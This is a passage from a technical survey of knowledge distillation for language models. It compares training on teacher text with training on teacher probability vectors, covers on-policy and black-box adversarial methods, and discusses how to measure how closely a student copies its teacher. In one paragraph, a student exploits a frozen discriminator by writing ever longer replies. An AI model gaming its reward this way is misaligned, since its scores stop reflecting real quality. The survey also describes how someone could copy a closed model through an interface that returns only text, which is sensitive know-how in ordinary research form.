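Kim and Rush suggest that sequence-level training works because a small student no longer wastes parameters on modelling the whole space of translations. If so, the smallest students should gain the most, but in their table they gained the least. Under beam search, the advantage over word-level training was 1.3 points for the 84-million-parameter student, 0.5 for the 49-million-parameter student, and slightly negative for the 8-million-parameter student. This last student, trained on Thai, also had far less data and a weaker teacher, so the comparison isn't a clean test of capacity.

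### Tokens and vectors along the same text

The students in the "both" row trained on the same beam-search translations as the sequence-level students, but with the teacher's vectors added to the loss, so comparing the two rows shows the effect of the vectors. Adding them lowered BLEU by 0.1 or 0.2 for the 84-million student and raised it by 0.8 or 0.9 for the Thai student. The 49-million student gained 0.7 with beam search and lost 0.2 without it. Perplexity changed much more, falling from 22.7 to 10.9 for the 84-million student and from 125 to 67 for the Thai student. The vectors restored much of the probability that beam-search text had taken away from human phrasing, and the best translation stayed about as good as before.

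Calderon, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Study of Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Generation*, made the same kind of comparison on four English writing tasks. The tasks were summarising news articles (40,000 labelled examples), writing questions about Wikipedia passages (17,500), explaining how one observation could have led to another (10,000), and putting Shakespeare into modern English (7,000). They distilled a T5 model with 737 million parameters into one with 60 million, and BART-large into a smaller BART with four of its six decoder layers removed.

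The table gives the percentage of the gap between teacher and student that distillation closed. A score of 0 matches a student of the same size trained only on the human references, and 100 matches the teacher. Each figure is an average over both pairs and four measures. Three measures compare the generated text with the reference, and the fourth is the model's loss on the reference.

| Training text | Signal | Summaries | Questions | Explanations | Shakespeare |
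|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | Vectors | 30.2 | 39.7 | 25.7 | 41.9 |
| References and one beam-search output | Tokens | 13.8 | −9.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| The same | Vectors | 33.2 | 30.8 | 27.9 | 49.0 |
| The same, plus outputs for unlabelled inputs | Vectors | 55.8 | 47.1 | 41.5 | 70.0 |
| As above, with several beam-search outputs per input | Vectors | 63.6 | 56.3 | 45.7 | 74.7 |
| As above, with several sampled outputs per input | Vectors | 73.0 | 58.4 | 48.2 | 81.7 |

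The second and third rows use the same text. Training on the tokens alone closed 3% of the gap on average, while training on the probability vectors closed 35%. But training on the vectors for only the human references closed 34%, so adding one generated output per labelled example made almost no difference when training on vectors.

The difference would probably look smaller to someone reading the outputs than it does in these averages. In the full scores for summaries and questions, replacing tokens with vectors on the same text changed BLEU by between −0.1 and +0.8. It lowered the loss on human references by 0.3 to 1.0, a large drop given that the teachers' own losses were between 1.3 and 1.7. The negative score for questions comes mainly from the small T5 student. Training on tokens raised its loss from 1.9 to 2.8, but its BLEU score fell only from 19.1 to 18.8. Half of the text in this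 comparison was written by humans. On that half, the switch replaced a human's word with the teacher's vector, so some of the gain may come from removing the human target.

In a smaller experiment, Attieh, Mickus and colleagues found larger effects on the output itself (*Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, 2026). They distilled two Qwen3 teachers into Qwen3-0.6B for translation from English. The teacher translated 100,000 sentences by greedy decoding, and the same run stored its 20 largest next-token probabilities at every position. One student trained on the translations alone and another on the stored probabilities. The scores below come from COMET, a neural network that grades translations; higher is better.

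| Teacher and language | Student before training | Text alone | With top-20 probabilities | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Spanish | 76.1 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Spanish | 76.1 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, Icelandic | 28.3 | 48.2 | 48.0 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Icelandic | 28.3 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 42.4 |

For Spanish, the probabilities more than doubled the gain from text. For Icelandic, they made no difference with the larger teacher but a very large difference with the smaller one, whose student scored four points higher than its teacher. Since that student beat its teacher, its score can't measure how well it copied. A weak teacher often has the right word in its list of likely next words without ranking it first, and a student that sees the list can learn from it. This could explain the Icelandic results, but not why the probabilities also helped so much in Spanish,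 where both teachers were strong. Attieh and colleagues trained each student once and updated only small added matrices (a method called LoRA), so a difference of a point or two could be chance.

### One output or several

The last three rows of the table from Calderon and colleagues all use vectors and vary only the text. There were four unlabelled inputs for every labelled one. Adding teacher outputs for the unlabelled inputs raised the average share of the gap closed from 35% to 54%. Using several beam-search outputs for each input raised it to 60%, and sampling the outputs instead raised it to 65%. The student saw a different output in each pass through the data, so the gain from variety didn't require longer passes. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 also gave an average of 65%, but the T5 student did better and the BART student did worse.

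This challenges the practice, dating from Kim and Rush, of training on the teacher's single best output. Beam search can improve a student's greedy translations, but it exposes the student to only a small part of the teacher's behaviour. Sampled text includes prefixes that beam search would never produce, and training on the teacher's probability vectors teaches the student the whole next-token distribution at each of them. Calderon and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which differs slightly from plain sampling.

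This part of the study did not train a student on many sampled outputs without next-token probabilities, which is the important condition for someone who has only text. A final experiment with GPT-4 as teacher did include it, on a small scale. The student, T5-small, had 3,000 inputs for writing questions and 1,500 for modernising Shakespeare. OpenAI's interface returned the five most likely tokens at each step, which usually held almost all of the probability. Training on five outputs instead of one, without probabilities, changed BLEU from 11.3 to 11.4 for questions and from 19.1 to 19.0 for Shakespeare.

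Adding the top-five probabilities to the five outputs raised the score for questions from 11.4 to 12.0 and lowered the score for Shakespeare from 19.0 to 18.9. With one output per input, adding them had no effect on the score for questions and lowered the score for Shakespeare by 0.7 points. These are averages over four learning rates, and individual runs varied widely.

Calderon and colleagues attribute the weak result to GPT-4 and T5 splitting text into different tokens. The benefit of using probabilities therefore depended on an alignment algorithm that matched each of GPT-4's tokens to one of T5's, and the matching was imperfect. A student token with no match in the top five was given probability 1, leaving only a single token as the target at that position. At other positions, the lists of probabilities omitted any GPT-4 token missing from T5's vocabulary.

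In the same experiment, GPT-4's outputs were poor held-out targets for choosing among training runs. The correlation between a run's score on them and its score on human references was 0.06 for questions and 0.12 for Shakespeare, compared with 0.57 and 0.66 when the held-out targets came from humans. This matters if the goal is to do the task well, but less if it is to resemble GPT-4, because the human references don't measure resemblance. On those references, a T5-small trained on human questions scored 17.8 and GPT-4 scored 13.6.

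### Ten years of translation research

Later work on translation hasn't shown either method to be better in general. *KD4MT* (de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 105 papers published up to October 2025. Word-level and sequence-level methods account for 92% of them, and sequence-level is the more popular. But even the most common dataset appears in only about a quarter of the papers, and the field has no standard evaluation, so one can't rank the methods by comparing scores across papers. The survey found no evidence favouring either method for compressing models that translate between hundreds of languages. The developers of NLLB, one such model, found sequence-level distillation slightly better in a small trial, but chose word-level distillation for their 54-billion-parameter teacher because it needed less computation.

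In almost half of the surveyed papers, the student is as large as the teacher, so limited capacity can't explain why distillation helps there. De Gibert and colleagues favour the explanation that generated text is easier to learn. The teacher tends to translate similar sentences in similar ways, whereas human translators vary their words and word order. The benefit is clearest in translation models that produce all their words in parallel. If a sentence has two good translations, such a model can mix half of one with half of the other, because each word is chosen independently of the others. These models depend on sequence-level distillation, which usually gives them one consistent translation to learn.

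This regularity has drawbacks. The survey cites studies in which models trained on generated text did worse on rare words, used a narrower range of vocabulary and syntax, and relied more on gender stereotypes when translating occupations. It also cites Dankers and Raunak, who link the method to more memorisation of training sentences and more hallucination. Most of these problems wouldn't show up in an average BLEU score. They are partly caused by beam search and other ways of sharpening the text, so training on plain samples may do less harm.

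### What text and vectors cost to produce

A model can score an existing text in a single pass, but generating text takes one pass per token, and beam search multiplies the work. de Gibert and colleagues therefore recommend word-level distillation when computing power is limited. But in sequence-level distillation the teacher generates text only once per training sentence, while word-level distillation usually runs the teacher again at every training step, so which method takes less compute depends on how many times the student goes through the data.

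Attieh and colleagues compared the emissions from the two distillation methods, using a translation teacher with 209 million parameters and students with 65 million and 16 million. They calculated how many tokens each student would have to translate before its lower running emissions than the teacher's offset the emissions from distilling it. Running students of the same size produces the same emissions per token, so the ratio between their token counts is also the ratio between the emissions from the two methods.

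| Corpus | Student | Break-even, word-level | Break-even, sequence-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, 6M sentence pairs | 16M | 1.01M tokens | 0.15M tokens |
| | 65M | 1.52M | 0.34M |
| Hindi, 13M pairs | 16M | 0.75M | 0.18M |
| | 65M | 1.86M | 0.50M |
| Icelandic, 23M pairs | 16M | 0.44M | 0.41M |
| | 65M | 1.00M | 1.47M |

On the two smaller corpora, word-level distillation produced roughly four to seven times the emissions of sequence-level distillation. On the largest corpus, it produced about the same emissions for one student and a third less for the other. We would expect this if emissions from generation grow with the size of the corpus, while emissions from word-level training grow with the number of steps. However, the researchers' choice of which version of each student to count may exaggerate the differences. They counted the version with one of the best available trade-offs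 between quality and emissions if the method had produced one, and otherwise the version with the highest COMET score, which may have trained for longer.

Attieh and colleagues conclude that word-level methods generally suit the 65-million-parameter student and that sequence-level methods become competitive for the 16-million-parameter one. Their results seem to depend at least as much on the corpus. With both students, plain sequence-level distillation was among the best trade-offs for Spanish and Hindi, while plain word-level distillation was among them only for Icelandic. Each corpus was in a different language, so the experiment can't separate the effect of corpus size from that of language.

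Storing the probabilities in advance avoids running the teacher at every training step. In the Qwen3 experiment, producing the training data emitted 757 to 1,048 grams of CO₂ equivalent. Training a student emitted 17 to 49 grams on text alone and 80 to 97 grams on the stored probabilities. Producing the data caused at least 90% of the emissions in both cases, and using the probabilities instead of text alone added only 3% to 8% to the total. These figures leave out the emissions from training the Qwen3 teachers, which nobody has published.

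Next-token probabilities take more space to store than text. At one byte per probability and three per token identity, a top-20 list needs 80 bytes per position, compared with three for the token alone. This is manageable for 100,000 sentences but expensive for a trillion tokens. Text is also easier to reuse, and public collections of generated translations now exist.

Calderon and colleagues estimated that a GPT-4 customer would pay about as much for five outputs with probabilities as for a single output. Their prompt was long, with three worked examples, but the model processes it only once, and the answers they asked for were short. A customer whose interface withholds probabilities therefore saves little money and loses whatever benefit the probabilities would have added. Attieh and colleagues note that closed interfaces allow only sequence-level distillation, even where word-level distillation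 would produce lower emissions.

### Corpus tokens against teacher vectors

*Let the Data Decide* reports the best-controlled large comparison. It compares two copies of its student trained with the same settings on the same text, none of which was generated by the teacher. One copy learned from the corpus tokens and the other from DeepSeek V3.1's top-256 lists.

The student with vectors scored higher on eight of thirteen standard benchmarks, mostly by small margins. Its largest gains were 1.8 points each on a reading test and a set of short programming tasks. The student with corpus tokens scored 4.2 points higher on MMLU-Pro and 2.7 points higher on a mathematics benchmark. The difference was far greater on the set of 500 mathematics problems, where the student with corpus tokens had also scored higher with 16 attempts. With one attempt, training with corpus tokens raised the score from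 3.0% to 13.0%, while training with vectors raised it only to 3.2%. On the 2025 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, the student with vectors solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem, while the student with corpus tokens solved 23%.

This result doesn't show that teacher text would beat teacher vectors. The tokens came from a corpus that its developers had enriched with mathematics and that was partly synthetic, so they may carry skill from other models. The student had also been made by pruning a larger DeepSeek model in three stages, each followed by distillation, the last on 200 billion tokens. More vectors therefore gave it more of a signal it had already been trained on, whereas the corpus tokens gave it a different one. The truncation of the vectors is another possible cause of the result.

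A third run, which used corpus tokens for mathematics and code and vectors for everything else, did better overall than either of the others. The teacher was more certain in mathematics and code and usually gave more probability to the token that came next, so a vector added less information there.

### Reasoning learned from text alone

The strongest evidence for training on sampled text alone comes from reasoning models. For its 2025 report *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples. Roughly three-quarters were worked solutions to reasoning problems, written by models in the R1 line. DeepSeek used neither teacher probabilities nor reinforcement learning to train these students. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning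 directly to a Qwen model of the same size, that model solved only 47.0%.

So a student can acquire most of a teacher's score on hard problems from text. The report doesn't include a student trained on the same solutions with R1's next-token probabilities, so we can't tell whether using them would have closed the remaining gap or reached 72.6% with a tenth of the samples. Such a run would have been awkward because R1 doesn't share a vocabulary with Qwen or Llama, and DeepSeek would have had to align the tokens as in the GPT-4 experiment.

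Another missing control is a student trained on equally long, correct solutions from a different source. DeepSeek discarded solutions with wrong answers, so the training text was better than R1's ordinary output. Some of the gain may come from training on correct reasoning from any source, and the students may resemble R1 less than their scores suggest.

### How many examples each method needs

None of these studies measured how many examples or steps a student trained on tokens sampled from the teacher needs to match the loss of one trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities. Xie and colleagues came close by counting steps, but they compared training on the teacher's probabilities with training on human text. Anshumann and colleagues sampled tokens from the teacher, but they drew several at each position, while ordinary generated text provides only one.

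Final scores don't show which method learns in fewer steps, because the students didn't all get the same amount of training. Calderon and colleagues trained each student for up to 192 passes through the data and stopped when its score hadn't improved for 16 passes. Attieh and colleagues also stopped their runs early. A method that improves slowly but steadily can end with a higher score under such a rule, even if it needs more steps to reach any given score.

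Anyone with a teacher's weights could run the missing experiment. They would sample text from the teacher at temperature 1, then train one student on the sampled tokens and another on the teacher's full probability vectors for the same text. Each method would need its own learning rate, and they would measure both students' losses on fresh teacher samples throughout training. The noise formula suggests that using vectors would reduce the amount of text needed much more for open-ended prose than for worked mathematics. If so, the success of the R1 students is weak evidence of how much text a student would need to reproduce a teacher's prose.

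## Training on the student's own text, with and without teacher probabilities

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the student trained on text written by a person or the teacher. In use, however, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. On-policy distillation therefore trains the student on text it has generated itself, using the teacher's next-token probabilities. Someone copying a model through an interface that returns only text can't get those probabilities, and several recent methods are meant to provide a substitute.

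### How mistakes compound

Suppose a student gets one token in a thousand wrong as long as its text resembles the training text. In the worst case, every token after its first mistake is also wrong. A reply of 100 tokens then contains about 5 wrong tokens on average, and a reply of 1,000 tokens about 370. If the student recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, credit the classical remedy to DAgger, a 2011 method in which an expert labels the situations that the learner reaches. With DAgger, the error grows in proportion to the length instead of the square of the length.

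Language models often recover from an odd word, so the problem is usually milder than the worst case. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 paper arguing that the mismatch may not be critical, and several later papers that blame it for poor generated text.

The source of the text also determines which errors training corrects. In the running example, the forward KL at the second position was 0.10 after "cat", 0.30 after "fox" and 0.50 after "dog" or "rabbit". The teacher writes "dog" or "rabbit" 8% of the time, and the student 25%. Averaged over the teacher's text, the second position adds 0.17 to the loss, of which 0.04 comes from "dog" and "rabbit". Averaged over the student's text, it adds 0.25, and half of that comes from those two words. Training on the student's text therefore gives more weight to the prefixes where this student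 does worst.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

Agarwal and colleagues call their method generalised knowledge distillation. One training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of prompts. With probability λ, the student writes a reply to each at temperature 1. Otherwise, use stored replies from a data set or from the teacher.
2. The teacher processes each reply in a single pass, which gives its next-token distribution at every position.
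3. Compute a divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions at each position, and average it over the reply.
4. Update the student to reduce this average, treating the reply as fixed text.

The divergence can be the forward KL, the reverse KL or a mixture of the two. The method is word-level distillation when λ = 0 and the divergence is the forward KL, and training is fully on-policy when λ = 1.

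Step 4 treats the reply as fixed, so the update ignores how changing the student will change the text it writes next. MiniLLM, a method from the same year, accounts for this effect with reinforcement learning. According to Agarwal and colleagues, MiniLLM needs several extra tricks to control noisy updates, reward exploitation and a bias in reply length.

In the sampled-token version, each token's score is the teacher's logprob minus the student's. At the first position of the running example, the scores are +0.36 for "cat", −0.22 for "fox", −0.92 for "dog" and −1.61 for "rabbit". Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The average score, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.17, which is the negative of the reverse KL.

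Every version needs evaluator access, because the teacher must score text it did not write. Full vectors of logprobs are also bulky to move between machines, so the training framework described in LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) requests sparse teacher scores instead.

The method also needs a student that already writes reasonable text. Agarwal and colleagues first fine-tuned their students on each task so that the teacher would have something useful to score. The teacher may also be unreliable on prefixes it would never have written, and a central question in Song and Zheng's survey is under what conditions its guidance stays reliable.

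### Four training schemes compared

Mixing student text into distillation was not new in 2023. A 2020 method called ImitKD had combined it with a fixed data set. Agarwal and colleagues went further by training on student text alone and comparing the result with three older schemes:

| Scheme | Source of the training text | What the teacher provides |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Data set | Nothing |
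| Sequence-level distillation | Teacher | Tokens |
| Word-level distillation | Data set | Full vectors |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Full vectors |

The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. Averaged over student sizes, the gains from on-policy distillation were 2.1 times those from the older distillation methods on news summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on school arithmetic problems. Some absolute gains were necessarily small. In translation, the teacher scored 28.0 BLEU, and the two smaller students had already reached 25.6 and 27.0 before distillation.

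The teacher provides probability vectors in both of the last two rows of the table, so comparing them shows the effect of training on the student's text. The effect was large when data was scarce. A student trained on its own summaries of 10,000 articles, with no human summaries, did better than one trained by word-level distillation on the full set of roughly 200,000 articles with human summaries. On arithmetic, results generally improved as the share of student text rose above 25%.

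A temperature setting reported in the appendix suggests that these gains didn't depend much on the detail in the teacher's probability vectors. For arithmetic, and for summaries written by random sampling, Agarwal and colleagues set the teacher's temperature to 0.1. This raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling, so if the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the top token ends up with more than 0.9999. Even (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) becomes 0.74 and 0.26, with almost nothing left for the third token. At most positions, the student was therefore learning little more than the teacher's most probable next token after the student's own prefix. A copier with chosen-prefix sampling could get nearly the same target by requesting one greedy token at each position, but a 300-token reply would take 300 requests. With this sharpened target, the experiments also measured skill at the task,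 not fidelity to the teacher's ordinary distribution.

The best divergence depended on the task and on how the student generated its answers. With random sampling, divergences close to the reverse KL gave better but less varied summaries. With greedy decoding, the choice made little difference. The arithmetic runs took 1.8 to 2.2 times as much computation when the student generated text during training as when they used stored text.

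### Cheaper than reinforcement learning

Recent interest in on-policy distillation comes largely from comparisons with reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own text but usually rewards only the final result. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from October 2025, gives the example of a student that answers "21" to an arithmetic problem. The reward in reinforcement learning shows that the answer is wrong, but not whether the student got the order of operations wrong or made an arithmetic error. A teacher that scores every token can show where the solution went wrong.

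Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that a model trained this way solved 70% of the 2024 AIME using 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. Qwen3's developers may have measured these GPU hours, rather than Thinking Machines itself. *On Policy Distillation* (jianyuh, 2026) puts Thinking Machines' efficiency gain over reinforcement learning much higher, at 50 to 100 times, so the saving evidently depends on what one counts. The post also discusses a later paper that found the sampled-token estimate brittle on long tasks.

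On-policy distillation can also transfer a narrow habit. LMSYS distilled a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that reasons more briefly into the base version of the same model. The student learned to reason more briefly and kept its performance, without any reward for solving tasks. The experiment ran on one machine with eight GPUs.

These results show why a developer with the teacher's weights would want to use them this way. They give little evidence about how much a copier loses without teacher scores, because most of them are comparisons with reinforcement learning, not with training on the teacher's text.

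### A discriminator in place of the teacher's scores

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) says that a substitute for teacher scores must extract useful guidance from the teacher's text and apply it to replies from the current student. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) do both with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the teacher's replies from the student's. They call the method generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

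The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives a whole reply a single score, D. For each prompt, it trains on one stored teacher reply and several fresh student replies, with this loss:

loss = −log σ( D(teacher's reply) − D(student's reply) )

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability, so the loss falls as the discriminator scores the teacher's reply higher relative to the student's. The discriminator's score for the student's reply serves as the student's reward. The student generates eight replies to each prompt, and an algorithm called GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Training alternates between the two networks, so the discriminator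 keeps adapting to the student's latest text.

In principle, this could recover a great deal of what the teacher's probabilities provide. Let q(y) and p(y) be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to reply y. If one of two replies, a and b, comes from each model, the odds that the teacher wrote a are q(a)p(b) to q(b)p(a). The best possible discriminator for the loss above is therefore

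D(y) = log( q(y) / p(y) ) + a constant for each prompt

GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the average reward, leaving the sum of the per-token scores that a copier with evaluator access would compute along the reply. But a real discriminator has to estimate this sum from a limited number of texts, and it gives only one total per reply, which doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered it.

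Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, with 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The students were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each student first trained by sequence-level distillation for one pass through the data, while the discriminator warmed up on the same replies. It then trained by GAD for two more passes. The baseline student trained by sequence-level distillation for all three passes.

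GPT-4o graded the students' replies against its own on a scale where 50 means equal quality. The five students' average score on LMSYS-Chat prompts was 47.1 before training, 48.9 after sequence-level distillation and 50.0 after GAD. On three other sets of prompts, it was 47.6 before training, 47.9 after sequence-level distillation and 49.5 after GAD. Human judges also preferred GAD, which won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every test.

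Some of this advantage may come from length. On LMSYS-Chat, the 14-billion-parameter GAD student averaged 439 tokens per reply, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for the sequence-level student, and level of detail is one of the grading criteria given to GPT-4o. The GAD student scored higher than its teacher, 52.1 to 51.7, so the score can't measure how closely it copied the teacher. The sequence-level student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, which Ye and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the teacher's wording.

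The discriminator has to keep learning. When it was frozen, the student began exploiting it after about 300 steps and wrote replies of up to 1,300 tokens. Without a warm-up for the discriminator, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from sequence-level distillation. Training the 14-billion-parameter student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs.

### One snapshot of the student's text

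In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop the discriminator. Before any training, they have the student answer every prompt once, and they pair each answer with the teacher's. After a brief warm-up on the teacher's text, they train the student with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair, here always the teacher's, more likely relative to the rejected one.

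The table averages GPT-4o's scores over the four students that both studies used. The GAD scores come from Ye and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues didn't rerun that method.

| Training | LMSYS-Chat | Three other prompt sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 47.1 |
| Sequence-level | 48.5 | 47.6 |
| GAD | 49.5 | 49.1 |
| SODA | 50.4 | 49.9 |
| The teacher itself | 51.7 | 49.8 |

For the 7-billion-parameter student, SODA took about 4 hours on eight H100 GPUs, compared with about 40 for GAD, and used 27% less memory per GPU.

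The rejected replies worked best when they came from the student. Replacing them with another model's answers lowered the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score from 49.2 to 48.0, and using deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini lowered it to 47.7. Replacing the student's earlier replies with new ones during training also lowered the score, to 48.5 when done after 100 steps and 47.8 when done after 200. Chen and colleagues suggest that the improved student's replies were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, which weakened the preference signal. They expect the same problem with students large enough to rival the teacher.

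SODA's loss has a different target from GAD's. Let s₀ be the original student, s₁ the student after warm-up and β the setting that controls how far DPO may move from s₁. With unlimited data and capacity, the loss is lowest when the final student's probability for each reply y is proportional to

s₁(y) · ( q(y) / s₀(y) )^(1/β)

This equals the teacher's distribution if β = 1 and there is no warm-up. DPO commonly uses values of β such as 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. A reply that the teacher gives twice as often as the original student does would then become about a thousand times more likely relative to s₁. In practice, training stops long before this point, but the formula shows that SODA pushes the student away from its original behavior without training it to match how often the teacher writes each reply.

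An experiment with a different teacher supports the general approach but reverses the ranking of the two methods. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,000 replies from GPT-5.1. After ordinary training on the text, the model beat its starting version in 79.0% of comparisons that weren't ties. Adding DPO raised this to 82.0%, and adding an adversarial reward instead raised it to 85.8%. Their discriminator was much simpler than GAD's and used only eight features of a reply, including its length and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. Preference training seems to refine imitation rather than replace it, since DPO without prior training on the teacher's text reached only 46.9%.

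### When the discriminator can't rank the student's replies

GAD's discriminator learns to distinguish the teacher's replies from the student's, but GRPO uses it to rank the student's replies against one another. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these aims can conflict. For a fixed teacher score and a fixed average student score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all the student's replies to a prompt score the same. GRPO then standardises the scores, which magnifies whatever small differences remain. Scores of 2.00 and 2.01 become −1 and +1, as would scores of 1 and 3.

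In one GAD run, the discriminator's scores in about 8.5% of groups had a spread below 15% of the overall spread, and this share stayed roughly constant during training. Cui and colleagues cut the share to below 2% by adding a term to the discriminator's loss that keeps each group's scores spread out like draws from a normal distribution. They also raised the size of each standardised score to the power 1.5, which widens the gaps between clearly better and clearly worse replies. The changes added about 0.1% to training time.

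With GPT-5 as teacher and a Qwen model as judge, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 47.1 after sequence-level distillation, 48.4 after GAD and 50.2 after the revised method. A 1-billion-parameter Llama student scored 43.0 after sequence-level distillation, 42.6 after GAD and 44.7 after the revised method. GAD's advantage over sequence-level distillation is therefore less reliable for very small students than the original results suggested.

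### Corrections that the student finds improbable

A teacher that returns only text can also correct the student's text. Ishmam and Marino did this with web agents, models that carry out tasks in a browser. The student first trained on successful runs by GPT-5.5, then attempted the tasks itself. For each failed attempt, GPT-5.5 found the earliest serious mistake and rewrote the student's reasoning, notes and action at that step and every later one. For each rewrite, it saw the same pages the student had seen.

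These corrections apply to situations the student reached, but the student assigns low probability to their wording. Ishmam and Marino measure this with a "perplexity premium", the student's average negative logprob per token on the correction minus its average on its own text. The corrections had several times the perplexity of the student's own steps, and their reasoning had up to about ten times. The student gave the actions much higher probability, so in ordinary training the action tokens that fixed the failure contributed only a few percent of the loss. Most of the rest came from the teacher's phrasing.

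To reduce the premium, they showed GPT-5.5 examples of the student's writing and asked it to correct the student in that style. They also gave more weight to sentences that made the corrected action more likely under the student, and added a penalty for moving far from the student's earlier way of reasoning. A student with 4 billion parameters then completed 41.1% of tasks, compared with 33.0% when it was trained with the same loss but corrections in the teacher's style. The difference is about twice its standard error, which is moderate evidence that style matters. With student-style corrections, an ordinary loss and no penalty, the student completed 36.3%, and chance could explain the gap between this and 41.1%.

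The choice of editor mattered as much as the style. With Claude Opus 5 as the editor and the same prompts and examples, the student completed 33.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.5, the teacher, completed 70.9%, far more than even the best student. Writing in the student's style also deliberately loses some fidelity to the teacher's prose, because copying that prose requires training the student on wording to which it assigns low probability.

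### How much of the benefit text recovers

Text-only methods seem to gain about as much as methods that use the teacher's probabilities. On LMSYS-Chat prompts, GAD improved the four students in the table about 1.5 times as much as sequence-level distillation did, and SODA about 1.9 times as much. Agarwal and colleagues reported ratios of 1.7 to 2.1 for on-policy distillation with full probability vectors. But these ratios come from different tasks, models and measures. They are also unstable when sequence-level distillation gains little. On the other three prompt sets, where it barely helped, the ratios for GAD and SODA are above 4.

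A direct comparison would train some students with a teacher's probabilities and others with only the same teacher's text. Neither GAD nor SODA was tested against on-policy distillation with teacher probabilities, and the main comparisons by Cui and colleagues also include only text-based methods. Outside researchers couldn't have run that test with a closed teacher such as GPT-5. Ye and colleagues also used an open teacher, Qwen2.5-14B, but their Llama students had different tokenizers from the teacher, so the probabilities couldn't be matched directly. For both Llama students, GAD beat sequence-level distillation by 0.6 points on LMSYS-Chat. A smaller Qwen2.5 student would have shared the teacher's tokenizer, so they could have measured how much of the benefit of teacher probabilities GAD's discriminator recovers.

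## How closely the student copies the teacher

Suppose a teacher and a student each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. They may fail on the same 20 questions or on two separate sets of 20, in which case both are right on only 60. The scores don't distinguish these cases, and they don't reflect differences in probability either. In the running example, greedy decoding gives "cat" from both models, although the teacher gives it a probability of 0.72 and the student only 0.50. The score is enough for someone who only wants a model that performs the task and is cheap to run. Someone who wants a copy of the teacher also has to measure fidelity, and most ways of doing that need more than text from the teacher.

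### Measures of fidelity

The strictest common measure is the forward KL divergence, which depends on every probability the teacher assigns. A cruder measure is the share of positions where both models have the same most probable token.

A third measure is the acceptance rate in speculative decoding, the share of tokens drafted by a small model that a large model accepts. The small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. If the large model gives a drafted token v probability q(v) and the small one gives it p(v), the large model accepts it with probability min(1, q(v)/p(v)). In the running example, the teacher would accept the student's "cat" every time, "fox" 80% of the time, "dog" 40% and "rabbit" 20%. The acceptance rate is then 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.78. At any prefix, it equals one minus the total variation distance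 between the two next-token distributions. *Directly Maximizing On-policy Expected Accepted Length for Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes a training method, LK-Losses, that uses this link to maximise acceptance directly.

Similar calibration is weak evidence of copying, because two models whose confidence matches their accuracy can still disagree on most questions.

Another way to compare the two models is to measure how often a judge can tell which one wrote a text. In the running example, if one of the models is picked at random and produces a single word, the judge can be right at most 61% of the time. If the chosen model instead produces 100 independent words, a judge who knows both models' probabilities would be right more than 98% of the time.

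| Measure | In the running example | What the tester needs from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.13 | Full vectors, or logprobs of the tokens it sampled at temperature 1 |
| Same most probable token | Yes | Its top token at each prefix |
| Acceptance rate | 78% | Its probability for each token the student drafts |
| Matching calibration | – | Its probabilities on questions with known answers |
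| Judge's accuracy | At most 61% from one word | Text |

A copier who has only the teacher's text can measure the student's cross-entropy on fresh teacher samples. In the example this is 0.94, but the copier can't tell how much of it is the teacher's entropy (0.81) and how much is forward KL (0.13). A perfect copy of a less predictable teacher could also score 0.94. If the teacher generated the samples at temperature 1 and a second student scores 0.90 on them, the copier can conclude that the second student's forward KL is about 0.04 lower. Such text is therefore enough to rank copies, but not to measure how far even the best one is from the teacher.

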